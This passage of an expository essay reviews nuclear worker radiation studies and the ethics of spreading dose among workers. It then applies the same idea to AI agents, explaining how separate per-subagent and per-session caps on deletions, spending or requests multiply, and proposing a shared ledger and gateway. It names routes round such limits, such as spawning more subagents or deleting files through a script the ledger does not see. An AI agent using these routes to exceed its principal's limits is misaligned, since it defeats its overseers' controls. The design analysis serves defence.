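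Richardson and colleagues took each worker's dose from badge records and compared death rates among people with different cumulative doses, matching them as far as they could on country, age, sex, decade of birth, social class and length of employment. They left out each person's most recent ten years of dose because solid cancers take years to develop. Their doses are in grays, which measure absorbed energy. For gamma rays, 1 milligray (mGy) is about 1 mSv.

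The death rate from solid cancer rose by 52% per gray. Hardly any worker receives a gray, and the average in the study was about 18 mGy, which implies a death rate about 1% higher. The estimate changes when the analysis includes only lower cumulative doses:

| Cumulative dose included | Rise in solid cancer death rate per gray | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All doses | 52% | 27% to 77% |
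| Up to 400 mGy | 63% | 34% to 92% |
| Up to 200 mGy | 97% | 55% to 139% |
| Up to 100 mGy | 112% | 45% to 180% |
| Up to 50 mGy | 138% | 20% to 260% |
| Up to 20 mGy | 130% | −133% to 406% |

These results are evidence against a threshold anywhere near 100 mSv. They are also what we would expect if the curve were steeper at low doses, but the evidence for such a bend is weak. Richardson and colleagues tested for one and found that, if the true relationship were a straight line, chance would produce a bend as large as theirs about one time in ten.

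The last row matters most for dose spreading because large crews receive doses in that range. Below 20 mGy, the data are consistent with no added risk and also with a slope nearly eight times the overall one. Any added risk at these doses is hard to detect even in a very large study. If 100,000 workers each received 10 mSv, about 20,000 would die of cancer anyway, based on the NRC's baseline of 20%, and the radiation would add 50 deaths at the NRC's risk estimate of 0.0005 per rem. Chance alone typically moves the number of cancer deaths in a group that size by about 130 in either direction.

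Leukaemia gives a clearer signal because it is rare without radiation. *Leukaemia, lymphoma, and multiple myeloma mortality after low-level exposure to ionising radiation* (Leuraud, Laurier and colleagues, 2024) studied the same workers and counted 771 deaths from the types of leukaemia that radiation is known to cause. The death rate rose by 268% per gray, with a 90% interval of 113% to 455%, and a straight line described the relationship between dose and death rate well. The absolute risk was small, at one extra death per 10,000 workers over 35 years, or about 31 of the 771 deaths.

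The estimates of harm in earlier sections use ICRP's figure of 5% per sievert. This figure assumes that a dose received slowly is about half as harmful as the same dose received suddenly, as it was by the Japanese atomic bomb survivors. Richardson and colleagues found no sign of such a reduction in INWORKS, so the earlier estimates, such as 27 cases for the American industry's dose in 1980, might be too low by a factor of up to two.

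The method of calculation matters about as much. *Nuclear worker studies that inform low dose risk assessment* (Richardson, 2025) uses INWORKS to estimate 11 extra solid cancer deaths by age 65 among 10,000 American workers who each receive 100 mGy between the ages of 30 and 45. The estimate from the bomb survivors' data is either 6.4 or 12, depending on whether the model multiplies a person's existing cancer risk or adds to it.

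### Criticism and contrary results

The study had no individual smoking histories. If workers with high doses also smoked more, lung cancer would account for most of the result, but excluding it lowers the estimate only from 52% to 46% per gray. Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which smoking causes and low-dose radiation is not known to cause, also showed little association with dose. Smoking is therefore unlikely to explain the main finding.

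The strong dependence of the result on hire date is harder to explain. Workers hired before 1958 show a rise of 20% per gray, with an interval that includes zero, while those hired later show 122%. Because of this difference, the epidemiologist Richard Wakeford called the results "disappointingly difficult" to interpret. Replying in *Worker studies and their interpretation*, Richardson, Laurier and colleagues (2025) argue that poor early dosimeters can't fully explain the difference, because they would also have distorted the leukaemia results, which hardly vary by hire date. They suspect an interaction with smoking, which was more common in some generations than others. In *Updated findings on temporal variation in radiation-effects on cancer mortality*, Daniels, Bertke and colleagues (2024) found that the longer time since exposure among early workers could not account for the whole difference.

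Wakeford has a point. The overall figure may be a fair average for the people in the study but a poor guide to the risk to someone hired today.

*INWORKS*, a summary by the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, warns that the study may overstate the risk because it left out doses from radioactive material that workers had inhaled or swallowed. But Richardson and colleagues found that risk rose by 82% per gray among the 84% of workers with no record of internal contamination or monitoring for it, compared with 21% among the rest. If missing internal doses were inflating the result, we would expect the larger rise among the workers who had been contaminated or monitored.

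Results from studies of other workers vary widely. Richardson lists 20 groups, including INWORKS. The cancer rate rises with dose in 15 of them and falls in five. However, 15 of the 20 confidence intervals include zero, so most of these studies could not distinguish a small risk from none. The five groups in which the rate falls with dose had 1,367 cancers in total, about a twentieth of the number in INWORKS.

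The most important null result comes from American nuclear power plant workers. The estimate, based on 8,445 cancers, is a rise of 10% per gray, with an interval of −30% to 50%. That interval is consistent with both no added risk and much of the lower half of the INWORKS range. These workers most closely resemble those in the American cases in earlier sections, and few of them can be in INWORKS, whose American members worked at four Department of Energy sites and a naval shipyard.

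Wagner, Kanter and colleagues (2025) claim more than the data support in *Reevaluation of Radiation Protection Standards for Workers and the Public*, an official American report for Idaho National Laboratory. According to Nuclear News' *INL makes a case for eliminating ALARA and setting higher dose limits* (2025), they recommend keeping the 50 mSv annual limit, dropping ALARA below it, and later considering a limit of 100 mSv. They argue that studies "have consistently failed to demonstrate statistically significant health effects" below 100 mSv at low dose rates. INWORKS is a counterexample, because its estimate for doses up to 100 mGy remains well above zero even if we widen the 90% interval to the more usual 95%, which gives roughly 30% to 190% per gray. The Idaho claim would be fair for doses below 20 mGy, but a failure to find an effect there is weak evidence that none exists.

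(The opposite mistake also occurs. Pappas writes that recent worker studies suggest a risk from doses under 100 mrem. The low range in INWORKS was 100 mGy, or about 10,000 mrem, a hundred times higher.)

If radiation caused no harm below a threshold of 100 mSv, dose spreading would also lose most of its purpose. In the hypothetical repair, ten workers could receive 50 mSv each without harm, so hiring another 90 to share the dose would not make anyone safer.

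Low-dose data can easily mislead. In *The risk of basal and squamous cell carcinomas of the skin*, Hunter and Haylock (2025) studied 172,452 British radiation workers. The rate of basal cell carcinoma, a common and rarely fatal skin cancer, rose by 85% per sievert. The slope was steeper at doses below 100 mSv and steepest among people hired since 1980, much as in INWORKS. When they allowed for where on the body each tumour grew, as a rough measure of sun exposure, the overall rise shrank to 15%, with an interval that included zero, and the excess among recent hires disappeared. Sunlight cannot explain deaths from internal tumours, but some other unmeasured difference between workers could produce a similar pattern. That possibility is a good reason not to base policy on the steeper curve yet.

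The other study, *Exposure to protracted low-dose ionizing radiation and incident dementia* (Frangione, Colman and colleagues, 2025), followed 60,874 nuclear plant workers in Ontario. Those with 50 to 100 mSv had a 50% higher rate of dementia than those with no recorded dose, though the interval for this increase just included zero. Workers with less than 1 mSv, averaging 0.34 mSv, had a rate 63% higher than those with no recorded dose. If radiation were the cause, nearly all the harm would come from the first fraction of a millisievert, and spreading a dose thinly across many people would greatly increase the total harm. This is hard to believe, because Canadians receive around 1.8 mSv a year from natural sources. It seems more likely that workers with no recorded dose differ from the others in some way the study did not capture.

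On this evidence, LNT is a reasonable working assumption for doses of tens of millisieverts but is untested at 1 or 2 millisieverts. The NRC kept it in the 2026 proposal because it had no accepted alternative. Zhang (2026) reports in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* that the agency accepts that newer findings in radiobiology complicate a straight-line extrapolation. Planners can be more certain of entry overhead than of the shape of the dose-response curve, because dosimeters can measure the overhead.

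### Adding up very small doses

ICRP objects to multiplying tiny doses by huge populations because the resulting forecasts of cancer deaths are biologically and statistically very uncertain, and because people repeat them without the caveats.

Suppose a release of radioactive gas gives 0.01 mSv to each of 100 million people. The collective dose is 1,000 person-sieverts, more than workers at Fukushima Daiichi received in the 14 years after the accident. At an assumed risk of 5% per sievert, it would cause 50 cases. The average American receives 0.01 mSv from ordinary sources in about 14 hours. Nobody can measure the effect of so small a dose, and the size of the population multiplies any error in the assumed risk per sievert, so the true number could be zero or 100.

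Plant operators know who is on their maintenance crews and have measured their doses, often at several millisieverts each, so they don't have to guess how many people will live downwind in the next century. The warning therefore applies much less to the totals in earlier sections. The 870 person-sieverts at Fukushima Daiichi came largely from annual doses above 5 mSv, which many workers received year after year. The resulting estimate of 44 cases could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but it is a sensible guide to the scale of the harm.

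The warning does apply to a single repair. An expected 0.025 cases is useful for comparing one plan with another, but it would make no sense to report it as the number of workers the repair will kill.

If trivial doses are left out of the total, an operator could make any collective dose disappear from it by dividing the work among enough people. Suppose a planner ignores doses below 1 mSv, and a job with no entry overhead delivers 500 person-mSv, split evenly among the crew. The planner would count the full 500 person-mSv for a crew of 100, who receive 5 mSv each, but nothing for a crew of 1,000, who receive 0.5 mSv each.

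It is better to publish the whole total and show how much of it comes from each range of individual doses, so that readers who doubt that the smallest doses should count can subtract them. In the Japanese figures for 2022, contract workers above 5 mSv made up 4% of the entries but received at least 46% of the dose, so a large part of the total would remain without the smallest doses.

### Who bears the risk

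People arguing about dose spreading often conflate how large the harm is, who is chosen to bear it and whether those people agreed to it. The dose-response curve helps estimate only the size of the harm.

If LNT is right and there is no entry overhead, a crew of 10 and a crew of 1,000 have the same expected harm. There is still good reason to prefer the larger crew, because nobody in it bears a heavy risk. Pappas reports Richardson's estimate that receiving 50 mSv every year of a career would add 20 percentage points to a worker's lifetime risk of cancer. ICRP's figure gives about 11 points over 45 years. Either is a lot to ask of one person so that others can have none, so the case for sharing the dose is very strong in this case.

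It is weaker for small doses. American safety agencies judge many other workplace carcinogens by the risk to each worker. According to Pappas, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration treats one death per 1,000 workers as a significant risk, while the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health recommends reducing exposures that add more than one cancer per 10,000. At a risk of 5% per sievert, these thresholds correspond to doses of 20 mSv and 2 mSv. In the hypothetical repair with an overhead of 1 mSv, a plant could meet the looser standard with 27 workers but would need 500 to meet the stricter one. Each worker on the larger crew would face a risk that a regulator might call acceptable, but the expected number of cancers would be nearly double that of the smaller crew.

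A lottery can also be a fair way to allocate the dose. If a plant picks ten workers at random from 1,000 volunteers and there is no overhead, each volunteer has a 1% chance of a 0.25% risk, or 0.0025%, the same as if all 1,000 shared the job. With an overhead of 1 mSv per worker, each volunteer's risk before the draw is about 0.0026%, compared with 0.0075% if they all share. Volunteers who cared only about their own chance of cancer should therefore choose the lottery. Those who prefer to share must value something else, perhaps that nobody has to know they received the heavy dose. That is reasonable, but under LNT the additional overhead causes some extra cancers.

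None of the plants in the earlier cases drew lots to assign dose. In practice, dose spreading has often meant moving dose from permanent staff to outsiders, which Melville's 1981 study of American temporary workers treated as a matter of equity. Sharing a risk among colleagues with similar pay and medical care is clearly fair, and much fairer than sharing it with people who were hired because they needed the money and who will have left before anybody checks their health.

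Medical follow-up of temporary workers is particularly weak. INWORKS includes only people who had worked in the nuclear industry for at least a year, so someone hired for a few short outages is unlikely to be in it. Britain's National Registry for Radiation Workers (NRRW), which supplied nearly half the people in INWORKS, also has limited data on contractors' employees. Minutes of the NRRW Governance Group (2025) record unease about collecting the data under present agreements, and note that contracting companies change so often that it is difficult to invite them to take part. The group discussed putting information about the registry into contracts between the licensed sites and the companies, so that contractors' employees would know about it.

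If short-term workers were suffering more harm than permanent staff, these studies would probably not show it. This can be fixed by linking dose records to health records, as Frangione and colleagues did with Canada's national dose register and Ontario's health records. Their analysis includes workers exposed for a year or less. Without such follow-up, spreading the dose makes the harm harder to detect as well as smaller for each person.

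### What workers can agree to

A worker who understands a risk and is free to refuse it may reasonably accept it for money. Many sensible people would take a dose of 2 mSv for a week's good wages, and forbidding this would be hard to defend.

The conditions are demanding, though. The worker has to know the likely dose, the doses from earlier jobs, and what all of these mean for health. The training film that compared a jumper's exposure with eating charcoal-broiled steak did not provide this information. The worker must also be able to refuse a job without losing the next one.

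Extra money for a higher dose can be fair compensation, but it also makes refusal harder and gives people a reason to hide their dosimeters. A plant could avoid some of this by paying temporary workers for the whole outage even if they reach their dose cap early, so that they lose no pay by reporting their doses honestly.

A worker's consent also covers only that worker's own dose. Each person on a crew of 500 can agree to receive 2 mSv, but probably nobody asked any of them whether the plant should have bought shielding instead. If one worker refused on those grounds, the contractor would hire somebody else and the total dose would stay the same. All 500 workers can therefore give valid consent even when the plant could cheaply have halved the total dose.

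Workers can also have a legitimate complaint when the collective dose is as low as anyone could reasonably ask. A plant might install shielding that halves the total, then give the remaining dose to a few day labourers who are afraid to refuse it.

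## Budgets divided among AI agents and sessions

AI systems can also divide a job among many workers. An *AI agent* is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as searching a website or deleting a file, and carries them out through other software. An agent can start other agents, called subagents, and give each a part of its task. A *session* is one continuous run of work, and a user can start another to get more done. Developers often cap the money an agent may spend, the files it may delete or the requests it may send to outside websites. If each agent or session has a separate cap, the total can keep growing while every agent and session stays within its cap.

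### A thousand deletions

Suppose a company asks an agent to clear out old files and lets each subagent delete up to 25. The agent starts 40 subagents, which together can delete 1,000 files. The job isn't finished, so an employee opens a second session and later a third. Each session starts 40 new subagents with new allowances, which raises the possible total to 3,000. A log that listed only the highest number of deletions by any one subagent would show 25.

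These figures are upper limits. If the company has only 60 old files, subagents that work correctly will delete 60, however many share the job. The cap matters when they misjudge which files are old. A manager who set the cap at 25 because the company could easily replace 25 files has put 3,000 at risk.

Splitting a task has an entry overhead too, in computing rather than deletions. Language models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and developers usually pay by the token. Suppose a task takes 1 million tokens of useful work and each subagent reads 10,000 tokens of instructions before it starts. With 40 subagents the total is 1.4 million tokens, and with 200 it is 3 million. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a guide to its coding agent Codex, warns that subagents use more tokens than a comparable single-agent run. Splitting can also save tokens. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, a guide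 for developers who build agents on its Claude models, says that the files a subagent opens do not pile up in the main agent's conversation.

### How agent products scope their caps

*Budget*, part of the manual for Docker's agent software, explains that if every agent had its own allowance, a run could spend the maximum N times over by starting N subagents. Agents that use the same named budget therefore share one allowance, and a budget for the whole run covers every subagent. But each new session starts a new budget, so three sessions, each capped at $0.50, can spend $1.50 in total.

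Anthropic's spending cap also counts subagents' requests. Once spending reaches the cap, the software starts no more subagents and stops any still running in the background. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* lists no default limit on spending or turns (a turn is one round of choosing and using tools), so developers have to set this cap themselves.

The cap covers one call to the software, which may be only part of a session. According to Anthropic's *Track cost and usage*, money spent earlier in a resumed session does not count against the cap, and a command that clears the conversation starts the budget over. A developer who sets a $5 cap and resumes the session twice can spend about $15. The software keeps a running total for the session and will report the full $15, but it applies the cap to each call separately.

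Other limits restrict the number of agents. By default, Anthropic allows three layers of subagents below the main agent and 20 running at once. OpenAI's guide gives defaults of six open agents and one layer. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, allows each agent five active subagents and runs eight at a time. These limits prevent a sudden surge in agents, but a new subagent can start whenever an old one finishes. With a limit of 20 at once, the 40 subagents in the example would still all run, in two batches.

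Time limits can multiply in the same way. Codex can process a spreadsheet by starting one subagent per row, and each subagent has a default limit of 30 minutes. A spreadsheet of 1,000 rows therefore allows up to 500 hours of work in total.

OpenAI has since moved towards a shared total. In June 2026 it merged a change to Codex by the programmer rka-oai (2026), in *[codex] add rollout token budget configuration (1/N)*, which defines one token budget for all the agents in a run. The budget can weight reading and writing differently. In the sample settings, ten tokens read count as much as one written, so agents that together read 500,000 tokens and write 50,000 use up a budget of 100,000.

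Most of these caps limit money, tokens or time, which mainly protects whoever pays the bill. Other caps limit particular side effects. LangChain, which makes a widely used toolkit for building agents, lets a developer limit calls to one named tool, such as a tool that deletes files. LangChain's *Function toolCallLimitMiddleware* describes counting the calls either separately for each run or across all the runs in a saved conversation. The second count is closer to a real total, though a new conversation presumably still starts from zero.

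ai-tool-guard's *rate limiting*, from the manual for a small software library, has an example that allows three deletions a minute, one at a time. Its purpose is to interrupt an agent stuck in a loop, and a person watching would have time to step in. If nobody is watching, three a minute comes to 4,320 a day.

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) compared eight toolkits for building agents. All eight had limits on repeated steps and on time, but none required subagents' allowances to total no more than their parent's. Ye and Tan were proposing such a rule, so they had an interest in finding the gap. They also describe an engineering team whose agents got into a loop in late 2025 and ran for eleven days, costing $47,000. That system had no budget, so even a crude cap per session would have helped.

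There are good reasons to cap each agent or session separately. The software can enforce such a cap without consulting a central record, and one faulty subagent can't use up the other agents' allowances. A session cap that never reset would eventually block a person who had more legitimate work to do. The person who opens a new session often pays for it, and can decide whether more work is worth the money. This argument is weaker for deletions and outside requests, because other people may bear the consequences.

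### A shared ledger

A shared ledger would work like a dose register that could also refuse an action. It keeps one account for each task and *principal*, meaning the person or organisation for whom the agents act. In the file-clearing example, it could work like this:

1. The company sets a total of 200 deletions for the task.
2. Before acting, an agent reserves the largest number of deletions that the action could cause. If the balance is too small, the ledger refuses.
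3. The agent acts, and the storage service reports how many files it deleted.
4. The ledger records that number as spent and returns the rest of the reservation to the balance.
5. A subagent draws on the same account, or receives a share that the ledger subtracts from its parent's balance.
6. A new session on the same task continues with the old balance, and only the company can raise the total.

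The table follows two subagents, A and B. The last three columns always add up to 200.

| Event | Available | Reserved | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company opens the account | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| A reserves 25 deletions | 175 | 25 | 0 |
| A deletes 18 files and returns 7 | 182 | 0 | 18 |
| B reserves 25, then its connection fails | 157 | 25 | 18 |
| An employee starts a new session | 157 | 25 | 18 |
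| The storage service confirms that B deleted 25 files | 157 | 0 | 43 |

The fifth step prevents the multiplication. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) states the rule as an inequality. For any agent A with budget B_A, own consumption c_A and subagents with budgets B_1 to B_n,

c_A + B_1 + … + B_n ≤ B_A

If every agent in the tree obeys the rule, the main agent's budget limits the whole tree. Suppose the main agent is allowed 200 deletions and keeps 20 for itself. It can give each of 40 subagents 4 deletions, and each subagent can pass on at most 4 in total to its own subagents. A replacement for a failed subagent has to draw on the same 200.

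If the main agent gave each of forty subagents a copy of its permission to delete 200 files, together they could delete 8,000. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, make this point about signed digital permissions. Two agents with the same permission can both spend the last dollar, even though copying the permission doesn't widen the kinds of action an agent may take.

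The sixth step avoids the kind of reset that weakens Japan's five-year dose limit. Resetting with each session would be worse, since anyone can start a new session at any time. The principal should also firmly define the tasks in the ledger, because the total would mean little if an agent could open a new account by renaming "old invoices" as "old receipts". The principal might also set a monthly limit across all tasks.

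### Where a ledger can go wrong

If one deletion remains in the budget and two subagents both read the balance before either acts, each will conclude that it can delete its own file. The ledger therefore has to check the balance and subtract the reservation in a single step, so that the balance is already zero when it handles the second request.

This is impossible if the subagents lose their connection to the ledger. Zhu and Wang show that disconnected agents can keep working safely only if each already has a share that no other agent may use. But fixed shares waste allowance. If 200 deletions are split equally among 40 subagents, one that needs 12 has to stop at 5, even if 30 others need none and hold 150 unused. For deletions this waste seems acceptable, since keeping a file a day too long rarely does much harm.

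Delayed effects are harder to handle. Zhu and Wang describe a budget of two payments, one each for workers A and B. B makes its payment. A sends one too, but the reply gets lost, so the controlling program treats A as failed and returns A's allowance to the pool. B then spends that allowance, and A's original payment goes through. The workers have made three payments on a budget of two, though each accounting entry looked reasonable when the program made it.

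A longer wait would not solve this, because a lost request and a lost reply look the same to the sender. Zhu and Wang keep the allowance reserved until the receiving service either confirms the payment or proves that it never accepted the request and will now refuse it. If neither happens, the ledger writes off the allowance. They report that spending stayed within the budget in simulated crashes, repeated messages and late completions. These tests support the accounting method, but they did not involve live AI models or a working business, so they don't show how often the method would interrupt useful work.

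The records may also be wrong. Anthropic warns that its cost figures are estimates from a price list stored with the software, and that the final report after a crash may show zero. If Docker doesn't know a model's price, it displays a warning but counts nothing for that model towards the spending cap. Such errors are tolerable in a rough budget but would matter more in a ledger that protected other people's files.

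A ledger that counts commands will record one deletion when an agent removes a folder containing 10,000 files. To reserve the right number, the software has to count the files before the agent deletes them. Docker checks its limits only between turns, so a run can exceed its budget by whatever the current turn costs. A few extra cents don't matter much, but checking deletions this way could let an agent empty an archive in a single turn.

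The agent should not keep its own count, just as a worker's employer should not be the only one reading the dosimeter. Zhu and Wang require every protected action to pass through a gateway that checks the reservation, and assume the agent has no other password or route to the files. If an agent can also delete files by running an ordinary script, the ledger will not record those deletions.

A hard total can also stop a job at a bad moment. An agent that moves files by deleting each original before it writes the copy could run out of allowance halfway through and leave the archive incomplete. The agent should reserve enough for the whole move before it starts, or write and check the copies before deleting the originals.

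### Agents from several operators

A ledger run by one operator covers only that operator's agents. Suppose the company also hires a second firm's agents to clear the same archive, and that firm's ledger allows another 200 deletions. The company may then lose 400 files even though both ledgers are correct. Combining the ledgers, as the NRC's register combines workers' dose records, would require common identification numbers for principals and tasks.

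Research on agent identity offers part of this. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes *identity binding*, in which a system checks the identity of a person or organisation and links it to an agent or its actions, without necessarily making the identity public. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) argues that existing schemes can show that an agent is genuine but don't tie it to a human who is liable for it. Both proposals aim mainly at accountability, but the same link would let a register add up what one principal's agents have done, if operators agreed to share their records.

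A common register would also reveal a lot about the people in it. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) discusses a national identity system for agents in China that hides users' identities from businesses and discloses them only to an authority acting under due process. A shared ledger doesn't need names either, only an account number that stays the same across operators. But a permanent number would let operators trace a person's activities, so a separate number for each task would be safer.

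Other researchers have proposed rules for whole groups of agents. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, treat the risks from many interacting agents as a separate subject. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, argue that very general abilities may first appear in groups of more limited agents, so testing agents one at a time is not enough. They propose controlled markets in which agents deal with each other under audits, reputation systems and oversight.

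How well a ledger would work in such a market depends partly on how open the agents' economy is to the outside, which *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) calls permeability. Every transaction in a sealed market can pass through one set of accounts, but if the market is open, an agent can buy a service from someone who doesn't know the ledger exists.

### Testing the comparison with radiation work

Ye and Tan base their rule on contract theory, real-time computing and research on coordinating agents. Zhu and Wang build on database methods for reserving shared quantities. Neither paper names radiation protection among its foundations, so the comparison needs its own justification.

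The comparison with spreading radiation dose holds for the arithmetic. If 40 agents spend $25 each, they have spent $1,000 in total. That total is even firmer than collective dose, which relies on the linear no-threshold model when used to estimate harm.

Spreading harm across AI agents lacks the main moral argument for spreading a radiation dose across workers, which is fairness. A dose limit spares each worker a heavy risk, but an agent's cap usually protects someone other than the agent. If a company loses 1,000 files, its loss is the same whether one agent deleted them all or 40 agents deleted 25 each. A cap per agent can still help contain a fault.

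A cap on the total burden agents place on any one outsider would be a closer match to the dose limit. Suppose 500 people each have an agent that may send 100 requests to outside websites, and all the agents choose the same small site. The site receives 50,000 requests, although no agent has exceeded its limit. It can count its visitors and turn some away, much as a worker with a dosimeter can leave the area, but a person whose records are held by several companies has no similar way to measure their exposure.

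Unlike deletions, radiation dose also has a standard unit weighted for health risk. One deletion may remove a duplicate photograph and another the only copy of a contract. A count of 200 deletions is at best a rough measure of harm, and a sensible ledger would keep separate totals for files with and without backups. Some harms also occur only above a threshold. A website may handle ten requests a second all day but fail at a thousand, so spreading requests over time can prevent the damage altogether.

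Agents are much cheaper to add than workers. A plant has to find, train and pay each newcomer, which gives it some reason to buy shielding instead. Starting another subagent costs little more than the tokens it reads. The French rule that scales a dose limit to the length of a contract would work for successive sessions, but 40 subagents running side by side for the whole task would each get the full allowance.

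Agents' errors can also be correlated. Two workers who receive the same dose do not usually develop cancer for a shared reason, but subagents may be copies of one model working from the same instruction. Codex's spreadsheet jobs, for example, fill in the same template for every row. If the template describes old files incorrectly, every subagent may make the same mistake.

Suppose each of the 40 subagents has a 5% chance of deleting 25 wrong files. The expected loss is 50 files whether or not the errors are independent. If they are independent, the chance of losing more than 150 files is about 0.3%. If they would all come from one shared misunderstanding, there is a 5% chance of losing 1,000. The 5% is invented, and real errors will mostly fall somewhere between these extremes. If the subagents shared a limit of 200 deletions, the worst loss would be 200 in either case.

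Software can check the remaining budget before each deletion and block any that would exceed it, whereas a dosimeter measures a dose the worker has already received. A strict limit on the total is therefore more practical for agents than for a repair crew, at least where all the agents' actions pass through one gateway.
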